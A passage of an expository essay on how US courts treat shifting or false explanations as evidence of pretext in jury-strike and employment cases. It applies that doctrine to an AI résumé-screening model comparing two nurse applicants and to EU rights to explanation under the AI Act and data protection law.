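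People can easily produce neutral explanations. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, had participants act as a prosecutor choosing which of two prospective jurors to strike. One was familiar with police misconduct and the other was sceptical about statistics, and the researchers varied which of them was Black. Participants struck a prospective juror more often when he was Black, but rarely mentioned race. *Negotiating peremptory challenges* reports that 96% gave one of the two neutral traits as their most important reason, and concludes that judges have little chance of discovering a lawyer's true intent. Norton also worked on the earlier casuistry studies, so this experiment extends them but does not independently confirm them.

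In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court checked prosecutors' reasons for striking Black jurors against the jurors they had accepted. The Texas prosecutors had used peremptory strikes to remove 10 of the 11 eligible Black members of a jury panel. They said they struck one, Billy Jean Fields, for his views on rehabilitation, but they had misdescribed those views and had accepted white jurors who held similar ones. When the defence pointed out the error, a prosecutor cited a criminal conviction of Fields's brother instead.

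The Court gave this substitute little credit. It held that if a reason for striking a Black panellist applies equally to an otherwise similar white panellist who was allowed to serve, that is evidence of discrimination. It also held that a strike must be judged on the reasons the prosecutor gave, so a judge cannot replace a failed reason with a better one.

The justices disagreed about how similar the two jurors must be. Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that a comparison is fair only if all of the reasons for the strike, not just one, also apply to the accepted juror. The majority replied that people are never identical, so requiring an exact match would make the rule useless. This dispute mostly does not matter when one applicant dominates the other. Nurse B has less experience than Nurse A and is no better on any other listed criterion, so the comparison holds even on the stricter view,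 unless the list is incomplete.

*Foster v. Chatman* (2016) concerned a Georgia murder trial in which prosecutors struck all four remaining Black prospective jurors. They said one of them, Marilyn Garrett, was divorced and, at 34, too young. But they accepted eight white prospective jurors under 36, including a 21-year-old who served, and three of the four divorced white prospective jurors. Their main reason for striking another Black man, Eddie Hood, changed from his son's age to his church. The Court treated the change as a sign that the reasons might be false.

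In *Foster*, the Court had the prosecution's own notes as well as the comparisons. The names of Black prospective jurors were marked in the notes and appeared on a list headed "definite NO's". A follow-up probe produces no equivalent of these notes.

### Better qualifications and changing explanations at work

Employment cases depend on a similar idea, pretext, which is a false reason given to hide the real one. In *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), two Black superintendents at a poultry plant said the company had promoted less-qualified white men over them. The appeals court had ruled that better qualifications prove pretext only if the gap is so large that it would "jump off the page and slap you in the face". The Supreme Court rejected this wording as unhelpful and accepted that superior qualifications can sometimes be enough to show pretext.

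It did not say how large the gap must be. Lower courts have generally continued to require a clear gap, and they do not punish an employer simply for misjudging who was better. Nurse A dominates Nurse B, but that doesn't establish the size of the gap, and two more years of experience and a certificate might not be enough.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the company said it had dismissed Roger Reeves, aged 57, for keeping poor attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate and that a manager had made insulting remarks about his age. The Court held that if an employee establishes the basic elements of a discrimination claim and presents enough evidence that the employer's explanation is false, a jury may be able to find discrimination without further proof.

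A court that finds an employer's explanation false may infer discrimination, but it does not have to. The employer can still win if, for example, the evidence shows that it had some other lawful reason. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's stated reasons for dismissing a Black supervisor but was not persuaded that race was the real one. The Supreme Court held that this disbelief alone did not entitle the supervisor to win.

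*Reeves* is mainly about false explanations, but courts also treat changing explanations as evidence of pretext. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court held that giving different justifications at different times can itself suggest pretext. An employer who only adds detail to the same reason has not necessarily changed it. If a hospital first cites "limited intensive-care experience" and later says it meant experience with ventilated patients, a court would have to decide whether the hospital clarified its reason or replaced it.

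### Why a model's late reason does not prove a motive

The Court in *Reeves* gave two grounds for inferring a hidden motive from a false explanation. A jury may treat a party's dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt, and the employer is in the best position to know why it acted. Both grounds assume that the person giving the explanation knows the real reason.

If a manager rejected Nurse A last week and only now brought up Nurse B's teamwork, people would suspect the manager of hiding the real reason, because the manager could have given it. A screening model asked a follow-up question may be unable to give the real reason, because it retains nothing from the screening call.

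Inferring a motive is open to dispute even for people. The legal scholar Krieger argues that discrimination law wrongly presumes that biased employment decisions are intentional, when many result from unintended errors in how people categorize others. If so, an evaluator could sincerely give a wrong reason. This makes the human case look more like the model's, although people usually have at least some memory of deciding.

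It is easier to defend the narrower inference that the stated reason does not explain why one applicant lost and the other won. This inference applies equally to a prosecutor, a manager or a model, and it requires no assumption about honesty. It does require some evidence that the same standard governed both decisions. A court can reasonably hold one manager comparing two files to one standard, but separate model calls may not have applied the same standard.

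None of this excuses the employer. A court would ask about the motives of the people who chose, configured and relied on the model. Parts of American discrimination law also apply to practices that disadvantage a protected group, even if nobody intended them to. If the employer adopts the model's new criterion as its defence, it also adopts the change of explanation, which a court could count against it in the usual way.

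### Who can put the two applications side by side

The employer can run the follow-up probe most easily because it has both files and both verdicts. An auditor hired by the employer can also run it, or submit pairs of invented applications to avoid using anyone's personal data. In an American lawsuit, the rejected applicant's lawyers can usually demand relevant records about the successful applicant, often under an order that keeps them confidential.

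All of these can fail if the evidence is lost or arrives too late. US federal rules generally require private employers to keep application records for one year, or longer once someone has filed a discrimination charge. A court can compare the nurses from their two résumés, but to repeat the screening it also needs the prompt and the exact model version. In *Foster*, the defence obtained the prosecutors' notes through a public-records request nearly 20 years after the trial.

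A rejected applicant who hasn't sued has much less access to information about the hiring decision. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of Galina Meister, a software engineer who had applied twice for the same job without getting an interview. She wanted to know whom the company had hired and on what criteria. The Court held that EU equality law gave her no right to that information, but said that a refusal to disclose anything could be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination.

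Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system. It covers decisions that rely on the system's output, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the affected person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems under the Act include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The employer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not entitle Nurse A to see Nurse B's application.

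The Act originally set this right to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the core rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so postponing them could delay the right in practice.

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The right may not cover cases where a recruiter genuinely reviews the model's output. The Court of Justice explained the right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible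 account of how the system had actually used her personal data to reach the result, and that a complex formula did not meet this standard. It suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is similar to what a tester learns by editing an application.

The Court also said that if an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. In the nurses' case, a judge could therefore read both applications while Nurse A received only a description of the difference.
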